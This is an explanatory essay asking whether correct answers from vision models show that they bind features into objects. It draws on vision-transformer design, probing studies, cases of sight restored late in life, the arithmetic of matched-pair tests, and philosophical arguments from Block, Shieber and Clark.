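# Whether behavioural tests establish object binding in vision models

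## What binding means and how a vision model represents an image

In the study of vision, binding means representing which features belong to the same object, not only which features are present. A feature is a single attribute, such as red, square or top-left. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle and a picture of a blue square beside a red circle both contain red, blue, square and circle. A system that recorded only those four features would have identical records of the two pictures, so it could only guess the colour of the square in each. Researchers call this kind of record a feature list, or a bag of features.

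*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the difference with two strings of ones and zeros. The "feature code" has one entry per feature, set to 1 if that feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The "object code" has one entry per possible object, where an object is a conjunction, or combination, of features such as red and square. Both pictures have the feature code 1111. If the possible objects are red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, the object codes are 1001 and 0110. The feature code can be worked out from the object code, since a red square guarantees some red, but the object code can't always be worked out from the feature code. The ambiguity is much greater in more varied scenes. Seven different sets of these four objects have the feature code 1111, and with three colours and three shapes, all present, the number of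 possible sets rises to 265.

### Three things called binding

Writers on vision models use the word "binding" for at least three abilities.

One sense of binding is grouping, which means sorting the regions of an image into objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) study this sense in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They ask whether a model encodes that two small patches of an image belong to the same object. In the first picture, grouping puts the four corners of the square together and keeps them apart from the circle. A model can do this without encoding that the square is red.

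Another is feature pairing, the representation of red as going with square and blue with circle. Huang and colleagues' object code captures this.

In the most demanding sense, binding means having an object representation, an internal state that stands for one object and carries its attributes together. Peters and Kriegeskorte's 2021 review, *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, describes how psychologists think people form such states. Early vision groups features into tentative "proto-objects", which depend on positions on the retina and so change whenever the eyes move. A limited number of objects then get a more durable representation, the "object file". When a golden ball rolls out of sight behind a blue box, its object file persists.

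Evidence for one kind of binding need not be evidence for another. Some networks divide an image among a small set of vectors, called "slots", ideally with one object per slot. Huang and colleagues note that these networks group regions well but often fail to associate attributes such as texture with the right object.

A system can also pair attributes correctly without representing objects. Suppose it stores "red, left", "blue, right", "square, left" and "circle, right" as separate entries. When asked the square's colour, it finds the square's location, looks up the colour stored there, and answers "red". This is late joining, which means storing attributes separately and working out which go together only when a question requires it. Unlike a bare feature list, late joining can give the right answer every time, because the shared location links the entries. But no state represented a red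 square before the question was asked. Huang and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both late joining and object representations. It measures how much information a representation contains about which objects are present, however that information is encoded, so either arrangement could score highly.

### Where the problem came from

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg argued that the brain theory of the day could describe which cells were active but not how active cells were related, such as whether they represented parts of the same object. He proposed that connections between cells switch on and off quickly, according to correlations in the cells' signals, so that cells responding to one object fire together. Li and colleagues credit him with bringing the word "binding" into neuroscience from computer science, where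 a program binds a value to a variable.

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that human vision registers features such as colour and orientation early and in parallel across the visual field, but identifies objects only later. On their account, a person has to focus attention on one location after another, and the features within the same focus combine into one object. Without that focus, features can combine wrongly, and the person perceives an illusory conjunction. Treisman and Gelade also warned against concluding from experience that people see whole objects at once, since people may be aware only of the outcome of a long series of earlier operations. The same caution applies to any system that readily reports "a red square", because one cannot tell from the report when or how the system combined the colour and the shape.

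Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the central statement of the binding problem for artificial networks in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trace the ambiguity to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early neural networks, and illustrate it with a network that cannot tell a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear. They wanted to explain why networks of the time generalised poorly. These networks needed a great deal of data and broke down under small changes. An agent trained on the video game Breakout failed when someone shifted the paddle. Greff and colleagues attribute this to an inability to dynamically combine information distributed across the network. Training fixes the connections in an ordinary network, so information takes much the same route whatever the input.

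A network could avoid the ambiguity by devoting a separate unit to every conjunction. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 feature units but 64 conjunction units, and each further attribute multiplies the number of conjunctions. Greff and colleagues instead object that conjunction units share no common format. Nothing about a "red square" unit and a "red circle" unit indicates that they share a colour, so the network cannot easily compare the two objects. They want much more than getting the colour of a square right. They want object representations that stay separate from one another, describe every object in the same terms, and act as wholes, so that when an object disappears all its features go with it.

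### How a vision transformer encodes an image

In the same year, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a network in which the routes do change with the input. The network is a transformer, a design researchers had developed for text, that takes pieces of an image as input instead of words.

The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of *H* by *W* pixels contains *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches of *P* by *P* pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. Each of these patches is a block of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. In the "Large" version of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' model, the token has 1,024 entries. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because the token would otherwise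 contain no information about where the patch was in the image.

The tokens then pass through a series of layers (24 in the Large version). Each layer begins with attention. The network computes three vectors from every token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score for that pair. It converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, averages all the values using those weights, and adds the result to the token. A small network then transforms each token separately. Because the weights depend on what the patches contain, how much information each token takes from the others varies between images.

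Patches exchange information only through attention, so Li and colleagues conclude that any grouping of patches into objects has to arise through it. Pairing an object's features also depends on attention, at least for large objects. If the red square covers nine patches, the centre patch contains only red, while a corner patch contains red and a right angle that could belong to many shapes. The network has to combine patches to represent "red square". An object that fits inside a single patch is easier, because its colour and shape enter the same vector at the start, without features from other objects. A test with small, well-separated objects may therefore require less binding than it seems to.

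Dosovitskiy and colleagues also add a summary token that corresponds to no patch. It takes part in attention like the other tokens, and its final state represents the whole image, which a classifier uses to assign a label. Huang and colleagues point out that different systems use different parts of a vision transformer's output. CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, computes its training objective from a single vector for the whole image. Most systems that answer questions about images take the full set of patch tokens. A single vector has to compress what 196 patch tokens hold, so it could lose the pairing of features even if the patch tokens keep it. CLIP's failure to match captions correctly would therefore be weak evidence about a question-answering system built on the same encoder.

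### From the image to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Usually, a small network connects a vision transformer, called the vision encoder, to a large language model. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this network is a single learned matrix that converts each patch token into a vector of the length the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. This merging matters for binding because two small objects that the encoder represented in neighbouring tokens may end up in one vector. Qwen3-VL also passes features from several layers of the encoder directly into layers of the language model.

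After the connecting step, the language model processes visual tokens much as it processes words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The developers of the later Qwen3.5 trained it on mixed text, images and video rather than adding vision to a finished text model, but it still has a vision encoder that supplies visual tokens to a language model, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes. This account rests mainly on open models because companies that sell closed models publish much less about how those models take in images.

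Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, state that most vision-language models encode an image once, independently of the question. The states at the image tokens inside the language model often do not depend on the question either. In a causal language model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so this holds whenever the image comes before the question. The question then affects only its own tokens and later ones. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) summarises studies that traced visual information moving from the image tokens into the question tokens in the early and middle layers, and then from the question tokens into the answer.

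Some designs, however, feed the question into the encoder. Han and colleagues' system runs part of the encoder several times, guided by the question. On a set of visual puzzles such as counting and path tracing, it scored about 11 to 15 percentage points higher than the same base models with standard fine-tuning. A single pass that ignores the question evidently omits some useful visual processing, though these puzzles do not isolate the pairing of colour with shape.

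In the usual design, the encoder could pair red with square before any question arrives, or the language model could pair them when the question's tokens draw on the image tokens (late joining). Tracing the flow of information cannot show which happens, because information would pass from the image tokens to the question tokens in both cases, whether as a finished object representation or as separate attributes.

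### Probes and interventions

A behavioural test measures only a system's outputs (its answers, errors or response times). With a network, but not with a person, researchers can also record every activation, meaning every number the layers compute, and change any of them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. To test whether a layer carries the pairing in the two pictures, they would run the model on many such images, save that layer's activations, train the probe to tell whether a red square is present, and then test it on new images. Success shows that the layer holds the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it, a limit that Huang and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. They also prove that no layer can hold more information about the pairing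 than the image itself does, so a strong enough classifier could in principle work out the pairing from raw pixels. The more computation a probe does, the less its success shows about what the model had already computed.

In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations and observes how the output changes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) describe two interventions in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, both on tasks in which a model counts objects of a given colour. In one, they cut off attention to the image tokens at a chosen stage and measured how much accuracy fell. In the other, they replaced the model's stored image states with those from a different image, and the answers shifted towards the correct count for that other image. This shift shows that the states influence the answer. A null result would show less, because information may reach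 the answer by another path when one is blocked, as Osaka and colleagues caution. To test binding in the same way, a researcher would alter whatever links red to the square, leave both features in place, and check whether the model now calls the circle red.

A vision model that correctly reports the attributes of objects may have represented the objects or may have joined separate clues. Its answers alone do not show which. The same problem arises with people. Some people whose sight was surgically restored late in life correctly name what they see but report that they are guessing from clues.

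## What people with restored sight can report and how they work it out

The best-documented of these people is a man known as MM. At three and a half he lost one eye in a chemical accident, which also scarred the cornea (the clear front surface) of the other. For some four decades he could tell light from dark but saw no shapes. A corneal replacement in childhood failed, and as an adult he reported no visual memories. Surgeons then restored sight to his right eye with stem cells and a new cornea. *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex* (Fine, Wade and colleagues, 2003) gives his age at the surgery as 43. *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade* (Huber, Webster and colleagues, 2015) and *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing* both give it as 46, which fits about 43 years of blindness.

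MM's new vision was very blurred. The finest stripes he could make out had 1.3 light-dark pairs per degree of the visual field, against 30 to 40 for people with ordinary sight. His retina responded normally and the optics of the eye were good, so Fine and colleagues attribute the blur to his brain. To allow for the blur, they also blurred the pictures they showed to a comparison group of three people with ordinary sight. The table gives the main results, with a dash where the comparison group wasn't tested because the task was too easy for them.

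| Task | MM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Name an outlined flat shape | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Give the orientation of a rectangle that differs from its background in contrast | 96% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Find a path of lines among random lines | 80% | 100%, 90%, 95% |
| Find a circular pattern in random noise | 73% | 80%, 85%, 100% |
| Give the colour of the object in front | 100% | – |
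| Say which shaded sphere bulges out | 100% | – |
| Count two overlapping transparent squares and say which is in front | 0% | – |
| Name a square or similar shape with illusory edges | no response | – |
| Name a wire cube in a still drawing | no response | – |
| Name the same cube in motion | 100% | – |

MM had no trouble with colours either, but he had much more difficulty with objects and faces. He identified 25% of common objects, correctly judged whether an unfamiliar face was male or female 70% of the time (chance was 50%), and chose correctly among happy, neutral and sad expressions 61% of the time (chance was 33%). He said he relied on single features of a face, such as the length of the hair or the shape of the eyebrows.

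His perfect score on the shaded spheres doesn't show how he reached his answers. People with ordinary sight see the bulge directly, but MM seemed to work it out by reasoning explicitly that light usually comes from above. He had been an expert skier while blind, following a guide's spoken directions, and after the operation he skied with his eyes shut because what he saw gave him a frightening sense of imminent collision. Over two years he learned to estimate the slope from the shading on the snow. Fine and colleagues describe this as becoming gradually more fluent, "if not automatic". With practice, an inference can apparently become more like seeing, and a test that scored only his answers might miss the change.

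MM failed in a different way with the transparent squares. Where two such squares overlap, the picture has a third region with its own shade. MM reported three surfaces, with the small central square in front. He had noticed every region but had not grouped the central one with both of the larger squares. After two years of sight, he said he had become better at guessing what he was looking at, but added, "What is the same is that I am still guessing."

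Huber and colleagues tested MM again in 2013, with new pictures because he had studied the old ones. He named about 32% of 41 household objects, while two comparison participants, who saw blurred versions, named nearly all of them. This time the researchers chose faces that differed little in hair length and eyebrow shape. He scored about 57% for gender and 45% for expression, neither distinguishable from guessing. His scores would be expected to fall if they had previously depended on hair and eyebrows, but with only 40 and 45 trials the fall was not statistically significant. He had not improved significantly since 2003 on any task the researchers could compare. He told them that he used his sight "where motion or color might be clues" and relied on touch and hearing for detail.

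### Liam McCoy, SB and Virgil

Liam McCoy could see more than MM before surgery and far more after it. He was born with albinism and was so nearsighted that he saw clearly only to about three inches from his nose. When he was 15, a surgeon added a strong lens to each eye. Before surgery, his acuity with the thickest glasses was 20/250, meaning he could read at 20 feet what most people can read at 250. Within about six months of surgery, his acuity was 20/50 without glasses.

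The neuroscientist Susan Barry, who met him five years after the operations, tells his story in *The Boy Who Learned to See* (2021), an essay adapted from her book *Coming to Our Senses*. She writes that he now saw lines wherever colour, light or texture changed, but did not know which were the edges of objects and which were the edges of shadows. Nearby things looked more like objects, but further away, he wrote, he struggled to tell whether "a bar of color" was the front of a truck, the side of a bus or the roof of a building. He saw the colour and roughly where it was, but had to work out what it was part of. In time he recognised more. One of the first people he knew by sight was a professor with a moustache and mixed black and grey hair, whom he recognised "automatically" across campus, though by hair rather than face.

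The psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described an older case, SB, in 1963. He lost his sight at ten months and received a corneal graft some fifty years later, according to *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*. Afterwards he recognised colours and simple shapes well but had great difficulty with faces and everyday objects. Sacks (1993), in *To See and Not See*, retells several episodes from Gregory and Wallace's account. When the bandages came off, SB heard a voice, turned towards it and saw a blur, which he realised must be a face because voices come from faces. He could read a large wall clock almost at once, having for years told the time by feeling the hands of a watch. In London's Science Museum he could say almost nothing about a lathe in a glass case until an attendant opened the case and let him run his hands over the machine.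 Then he stepped back, opened his eyes and said, "Now that I've felt it I can see."

Sacks's own subject was Virgil, a fifty-year-old man who had been nearly blind since early childhood. Five weeks after a surgeon removed the cataract from his right eye, Virgil could point to the cars in a car park and name their colours, but he would not have recognised his own. He saw his cat's paw, nose, tail and ear without seeing the cat as a whole, and he kept confusing it with the dog, which was also black and white. A month after the operation, his wife wrote in her journal that he had "finally put a tree together". At the zoo he identified animals by a single feature or by how they moved, recognising the giraffe by its height and the kangaroo by its leaping.

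### Grouping in still and moving pictures

Virgil's separate paws and MM's three squares are failures of grouping, and grouping can depend heavily on the kind of information in a picture. MM called a still drawing of a wire cube "a square with lines". When Fine and colleagues simulated the cube moving in depth, he saw a cube immediately. A brain area that processes motion also responded with normal strength in MM, whereas faces and objects produced little activity in the areas that usually respond to them. MM could combine lines into a solid object from motion but not from perspective, so a researcher who used only the still drawing might have concluded that he could not do it at all.

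Three people in India who were born blind showed a similar pattern after treatment. They took part in Project Prakash, which arranges eye surgery for blind children and young people there and studies how their vision develops. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues, 2009) reports that the usual cues in a still picture, such as lines that continue smoothly past a crossing and the way edges meet, did little to help them divide it into objects. Motion helped a great deal. It let them join the parts of an object and helped them learn to recognise stationary objects. Their performance improved over 10 to 18 months. Ostrovsky and colleagues say the three acquired object representations, but they inferred this from what the three could recognise.

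Overlapping shapes were among the hard cases for these three, and they are hard for other beginners too. *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods* compares the three with seven people, blind from birth, who had learned to use a device that turns images into sounds. Seven sighted people with no training on the device scored 40% on overlapping line drawings and 37% on overlapping transparent shapes. The blind users did significantly better on both. They had never seen anything, so their success must have come from learning to interpret the sounds. People can evidently learn to separate overlapping shapes this way without early visual experience.

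More recent work from Project Prakash found little progress in the first months. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Gestalt processing in late-sighted children and deep neural networks*, tested ten children before surgery and one month after it. The children saw six displays, with ten trials each, and had to say whether the pattern ran horizontally or vertically. One display was an evenly spaced grid in which the elements in alternate rows, or alternate columns, shared the same brightness. Other displays used shape, closeness or connecting lines as the cue. The children did poorly throughout and showed no clear improvement, and the five who were retested at about four months still did poorly. Gupta, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *Compromised symmetry perception following prolonged visual deprivation*, found that symmetry perception was also weak.

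Vogelsang and colleagues also gave the grouping displays to two versions of AlexNet, an image-classifying network. One was trained only on sharp images, and the other was trained on blurred images first, to roughly imitate an infant's developing eyesight. On pictures where shape and texture conflicted, the blur-first version relied on overall shape in 66% of its correct decisions, compared with 46% for the other. But both scored low on grouping, measured from their activations. A preference for overall shape is therefore poor evidence that a network groups elements the way people do.

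Other research uses illusory edges. In a Kanizsa square, four black discs each have a quarter missing, and the gaps face inwards like the corners of a square. Most people see a white square lying over the discs, although most of its outline is not drawn. In *The development of visual feature binding processes after visual deprivation*, Putzar, Hötting and colleagues (2007) asked people born with cataracts in both eyes to find such figures among distractors. The participants had undergone surgery between the ages of 1 and 17 months. Those treated after five or six months took relatively longer than matched participants with ordinary sight, and in a second experiment they missed more of the figures.

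Putzar and colleagues interpret this as a deficit in "feature binding", and Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) use the same phrase to summarise it in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired*. However, the task requires grouping, since a person has to join separate edges into one surface but need not attach any colour to it. The finding is also in dispute, because *The role of early visual input in the development of contour interpolation* reports a deficit in people born with a cataract in one eye but not in those born with cataracts in both.

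McKyton, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2015) studied people in Ethiopia whose early-onset cataracts were not removed until after the age of five (*The Limits of Shape Recognition following Late Emergence from Blindness*). The patients soon learned to find the odd item in an array when it differed in colour, size or shape. They generally could not find it when only illusory edges, shading or overlap between objects distinguished it, and they improved little within a year. MM succeeded with shading and overlap, but he had had three and a half years of ordinary sight before going blind, and he seems to have used reasoning for the shading.

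Later work by the same group shows that some integration can be learned. Orlov, Raveh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, tested 23 Ethiopian children with a similar history. A cross-like shape passed behind a slit, which showed only a sliver at a time, and the child then chose between that shape and a flipped version. If the slit was narrower than 26.6% of the shape's length, no single view was enough to tell the two apart, so the child had to combine views across time. Eleven of the children took the test repeatedly. In their first session, six of them needed a wider slit than that. By the last session, after an average of 210 trials, ten of the 11 could manage with a narrower one.

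The children might have learned a trick that worked only for the cross. Orlov and colleagues tested this with 48 new shapes, each of which crossed the slit only once. Seven of 21 children succeeded with slits too narrow for them to choose correctly from a single view, and six of those seven had practised on the cross. Nine others managed the cross but not the new shapes. A shape-specific trick is therefore unlikely to explain the seven children's success. The test can't show whether they saw a whole shape or deliberately assembled one from remembered slivers, because both would produce the same choice.

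### Whether colours go to the right shapes

These tests measure whether people can tell which edges, regions or glimpses make up one thing, or what the thing is. In none of the failures described so far did anyone attribute one object's colour to another. Virgil sometimes called yellow "pink", but he knew it was the colour of a banana, and Sacks attributed the error to his forgetting which name went with the colour.

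Researchers seem not to have looked for errors in pairing features such as colour and shape in people with restored sight. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 42 studies of people who were blind within their first year and remained so for at least two years. Colour perception and the recognition of simple flat shapes were generally close to normal, while depth, overlapping images and the finer details of faces caused difficulty. The review covers many skills but includes no test of which colour goes with which shape when several of each are present.

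A simple test could check whether people with restored sight match colours to the right shapes. A researcher could show them a red square beside a blue circle, swap the colours on other trials, and ask for the colour of the square each time. A researcher could also use a "misbinding" illusion, which makes people combine features wrongly, as Tsurumi, Kanazawa and Yamaguchi (2024) did with babies in *Development of feature-binding in infants*. Some people with brain injuries miscombine colours and shapes without any illusion. Until someone runs such a test with people who have regained their sight, the evidence about how they pair features is indirect.

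Fine and colleagues came closest when they asked MM for the colour of the object in front. He was always right. He must have linked a colour to a position in depth, because knowing only that there were two colours and two positions would not have told him which colour was in front. But he could have made that link by late joining. When one shape partly covers another, the nearer shape's edge is unbroken, so he could have found that edge and then checked the colour beside it. The task also paired colour with depth, not with shape. Virgil's remarks in the car park are informal evidence of the same sort, since he pointed at each car as he gave its colour.

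Several other successes required no pairing. McKyton and colleagues' participants could find an odd item from its colour alone or its shape alone. Pant and colleagues found that people born with cataracts experience the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, as strongly as people with ordinary sight. This was true even when they lifted a cube by a ribbon and could judge its size only by eye, so the size they saw affected the weight they felt. But they judged one cube at a time, so there was no second cube whose size they could have paired with the wrong weight.

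Colour helps many of these people recognise things. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues studied ten children who were born blind and had gained sight months or years before the test. The children recognised markedly fewer pictures when the colour was removed, while children of the same age with ordinary sight showed no such drop. The result fits what MM said about using colour as a clue. But if a picture shows a single object, a child can use "yellow" as evidence of a banana without working out which of several objects is yellow.

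A person who cannot name an object may still see it as a whole. In *Learning to see*, the philosopher Boyd Millar argues that at least some newly sighted people see unified things with definite boundaries from the start, even though they cannot yet say what shape those things are. Millar relies partly on an experiment that Richard Held and colleagues published in 2011. Within 48 hours of surgery, five people born blind looked at a toy block and then picked it out from a pair. They were right 92% of the time. When they had only felt the first block, they did little better than chance at finding it by sight. They could evidently see enough of a block's shape to recognise it, but could not match what they saw to what they had felt.

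Such blocks, seen one or two at a time, are far easier to separate than overlapping transparent squares or a black-and-white cat. So Held's result is compatible with the grouping failures, but it weakens any general claim that newly sighted people see only features that aren't grouped into objects.

### Acuity, years of blindness and self-report

Poor acuity could also explain the failures. May and colleagues calculated the average acuity of 149 people after treatment, and at that level letters had to be about eleven times the normal size. Virgil's case is especially hard to interpret because the centre of his retina barely worked and his eyes wandered off whatever he tried to look at. Those problems alone might explain why he saw a paw and then a tail but never the whole cat.

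Blur cannot explain everything, however. Huber, Fine and Orlov and their colleagues all showed blurred pictures to people with ordinary sight, who still did much better than people with restored sight. But the comparison groups had learned to see with sharp vision and could draw on that experience when looking at blurred pictures. Two individual cases also count against acuity as the only cause. Liam McCoy saw a tangle of lines although his acuity reached 20/50. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* (Ostrovsky, Andalman and Sinha, 2006) describes a woman, S.R.D., who had surgery at the age of 12. Twenty years later, she did well on a wide range of complex visual tasks although her acuity was still poor. In Orlov and colleagues' study, children with better acuity did better at first, but how much the children improved with practice did not depend on their acuity.

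Years without sight can apparently harm recognition even in someone who once had it. *Vision after 53 years of blindness* (Šikl, Šimeček and colleagues, 2013) describes KP, a 71-year-old man who had grown up with ordinary vision, lost his sight as an adult and regained it after 53 years. May and colleagues count him and MM among people whom decades of blindness left with severe difficulty in recognition, especially of faces. MM's difficulties might come from missing the later years of childhood vision, from the four decades of blindness that followed, or from both. People who have been blind for long periods also know little about how things look. Virgil thought a gorilla resembled a large man until he felt a bronze statue of one. He could then point out the live animal's short legs and the ridge on its head, although his eyesight had not improved.

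Much of the evidence about method comes from what people say about themselves, which makes it hard to interpret. MM's remark about guessing concerned what he was looking at, and he may have seen the colour of each thing without guessing. People may also make inferences without feeling that they are guessing. Liam McCoy recognised his professor automatically, but from the hair. Virgil liked watching baseball on television and could describe who was batting and what was happening, but he was lost when his visitors turned off the sound. Sacks concluded that Virgil had seen little more than streaks of light, colour and movement, and had been filling in the rest from the commentary, quickly and perhaps without knowing it.

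## Why a correct answer does not show how the attributes were joined

A vision model can reach a correct answer in more than one way, just as Virgil could follow a baseball game on television largely because he heard the commentary. Suppose someone shows a model a red square beside a blue circle and asks, "What colour is the square?" At least three kinds of system would answer "red".

A system with an object representation can read the colour from the state that represents the square. A system with only a feature list can still answer "red" if most squares in its training data were red. A system that joins attributes late can look up the square's location and then the colour stored there.

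A correct answer favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose 90% of the squares in a test are red. A system that always answers "red" has a 90% chance of getting any one question right, so one correct answer is hardly evidence against it. Twenty correct answers are better evidence, because it would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. But an object representation and late joining, if both work properly, give the right answer every time, so more questions of this kind will never favour one over the other.

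### What matched pairs rule out

In that test, the system that always says "red" would get an overall score of 90%, although it has no information about which colour goes with which shape. Matched pairs of images prevent this. The two images contain the same features in different combinations. For example, one shows a red square and a blue circle, and the other shows a blue square and a red circle. The system scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images.

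Both images have the same feature list, so a system that has only this list must treat them alike. If it always answers "red", it gets one image right and the other wrong, and scores 0% because both answers must be right. If it answers "red" with probability *p* and "blue" otherwise, it is right about the first image with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. Its chance of getting both right is *p*(1 − *p*), which equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)² and so never exceeds 25%. The value of *p* may differ between pairs, but the limit holds for each pair and therefore for the average.

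| System | Test in which 90% of squares are red and the rest blue | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list, always says "red" | 90% | 0% |
| Feature list, says "red" 90% of the time | 82% | 9% |
| Feature list, says "red" half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Late joining by location | 100% | 100% |
| Object representation | 100% | 100% |

A system with only a feature list has at best about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten matched pairs in a row right.

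These figures depend on two precautions. First, the tester has to present the images separately. A system that received both at once could assign the two answers at random, one to each image, and get both right half the time. Second, the images must differ only in how the features are paired. If the circle is as wide as the square, it covers only about 79% of the square's area, so the picture with the red square contains more red than blue, and the other picture the reverse. A system that measured only the total amount of each colour could then answer every pair correctly. Varying the sizes of the shapes removes this clue.

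A system that joins attributes late passes even a carefully built test. In the first image, it finds the square on the left, finds red on the left, and answers "red". In the second, it finds the square on the left, finds blue there, and answers "blue". It still passes if the shapes move, because it looks up their locations afresh in each image.

Imperfect scores do not distinguish late joining from object representations either. A late-joining system that looks up the wrong location 10% of the time gets both images right in 81% of pairs. A system whose object representations contain the wrong colour 10% of the time gets the same score. Matched pairs can therefore rule out a feature list but not late joining.

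### The case for trusting answers

Some researchers would say the remedy is a more varied test. Shieber (2007) defends a similar view about intelligence in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Shieber asks what a judge can conclude about a machine's general ability from a limited number of exchanges.

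He compares the problem to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a system can answer no more than half of all possible questions correctly, the probability that it gets more than 75% of *k* randomly chosen questions right is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Luck is therefore a negligible explanation for a high score on a large random test.

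A system might instead have memorised the answers. Shieber called this the best argument against behavioural tests in his 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*. He replied that the storage needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no realistic machine could pass a long test that way. The same reasoning applies to pictures. With eight colours and eight shapes there are 64 possible objects, about 17 million possible rows of four objects, and more than 10¹⁸ possible rows of ten. A model that answers correctly about randomly chosen rows of ten cannot have stored an answer for each row, so it must be using the picture.

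This is a strong argument against memorisation, but it does not count against late joining, which needs very little storage. For a row of ten objects, the system stores ten colours with their locations and ten shapes with theirs. Shieber claims only to have answered one argument against the Turing test, and leaves open whether another succeeds.

Behavioural tests can also measure mistakes and response times, which may carry information about the process. Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, asked people to memorise arrays of coloured, tilted items. After a short delay, the researchers gave one feature of an item as a cue and asked for its other features. People sometimes reported a feature of the wrong item, and did so more often when the two items were similar in the feature used as the cue. Schneegans and Bays accounted for these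 errors in quantitative detail with a model of memory in which individual neurons respond to conjunctions of features.

This kind of evidence can count against a precisely specified mechanism. It is much less useful for choosing between "late joining" and "object representation" in general, because versions of both can predict the same mistakes. For example, mistakes about two squares close together might occur because their locations are easily confused or because their object representations are.

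### The case for looking inside

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that sensible answers are not enough to show intelligence. He defends "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

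Block's example is a machine whose programmers have recorded every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches for the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

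Block anticipates the objection that no machine could store so many conversations, which he puts at roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber accepts this logic but disagrees with Block about what a passing score would show about a machine that someone could build.

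Block extends the argument to sight by imagining Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of dot pictures, like those in a newspaper. The number of such pictures is finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. The same holds for a vision model that receives digital images, although the number of possible 224-by-224 colour images has more than 362,000 digits.

He also describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the game against the other. Jones's moves are therefore not evidence that he is good at chess.

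Late joining is much less like cheating than either example, because a late-joining system works out its answer from the picture, whereas the recorded replies and the copied moves come from someone else's thinking. Block also thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument therefore supports the claim that correct answers do not reveal the process behind them, but it doesn't show that late joining is inferior or that it fails to count as binding.

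Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, adds that wrong answers can mislead too. He distinguishes what a system does (performance) from its underlying knowledge or capacity (competence). Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers gave people a similar restriction, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

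A model that fails matched pairs may still have object representations. It might accurately represent a blue square yet output "red" because training made "red" the usual answer to questions about squares. The image it received might also have been too coarse to show the shapes. A tester has to rule out such causes before treating failure as evidence that the pairing is missing.

Firestone recommends a mixture of methods in which behavioural comparisons remain essential. Like behavioural tests, studies of a network's internal states can mislead, for instance when the network and a person received different visual detail.

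### Joining by location as binding

Others would reject the assumption that late joining falls short. The philosopher Austen Clark, in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), starts with two schemes for decorating a room, matte red next to glossy green and glossy red next to matte green. People can tell them apart. Suppose one part of the visual system registers that something is matte and another registers that something is red. It doesn't follow that anything is both. To reach that conclusion, the system needs three premises:

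1. *a* is matte.
2. *b* is red.
3. *a* = *b*.

The third premise joins the attributes. Clark argues that this premise comes from location, so "matte" is joined to whatever other feature is at the same place at the same time. His view agrees with Treisman and Gelade's account, in which attention to a location combines the features found there.

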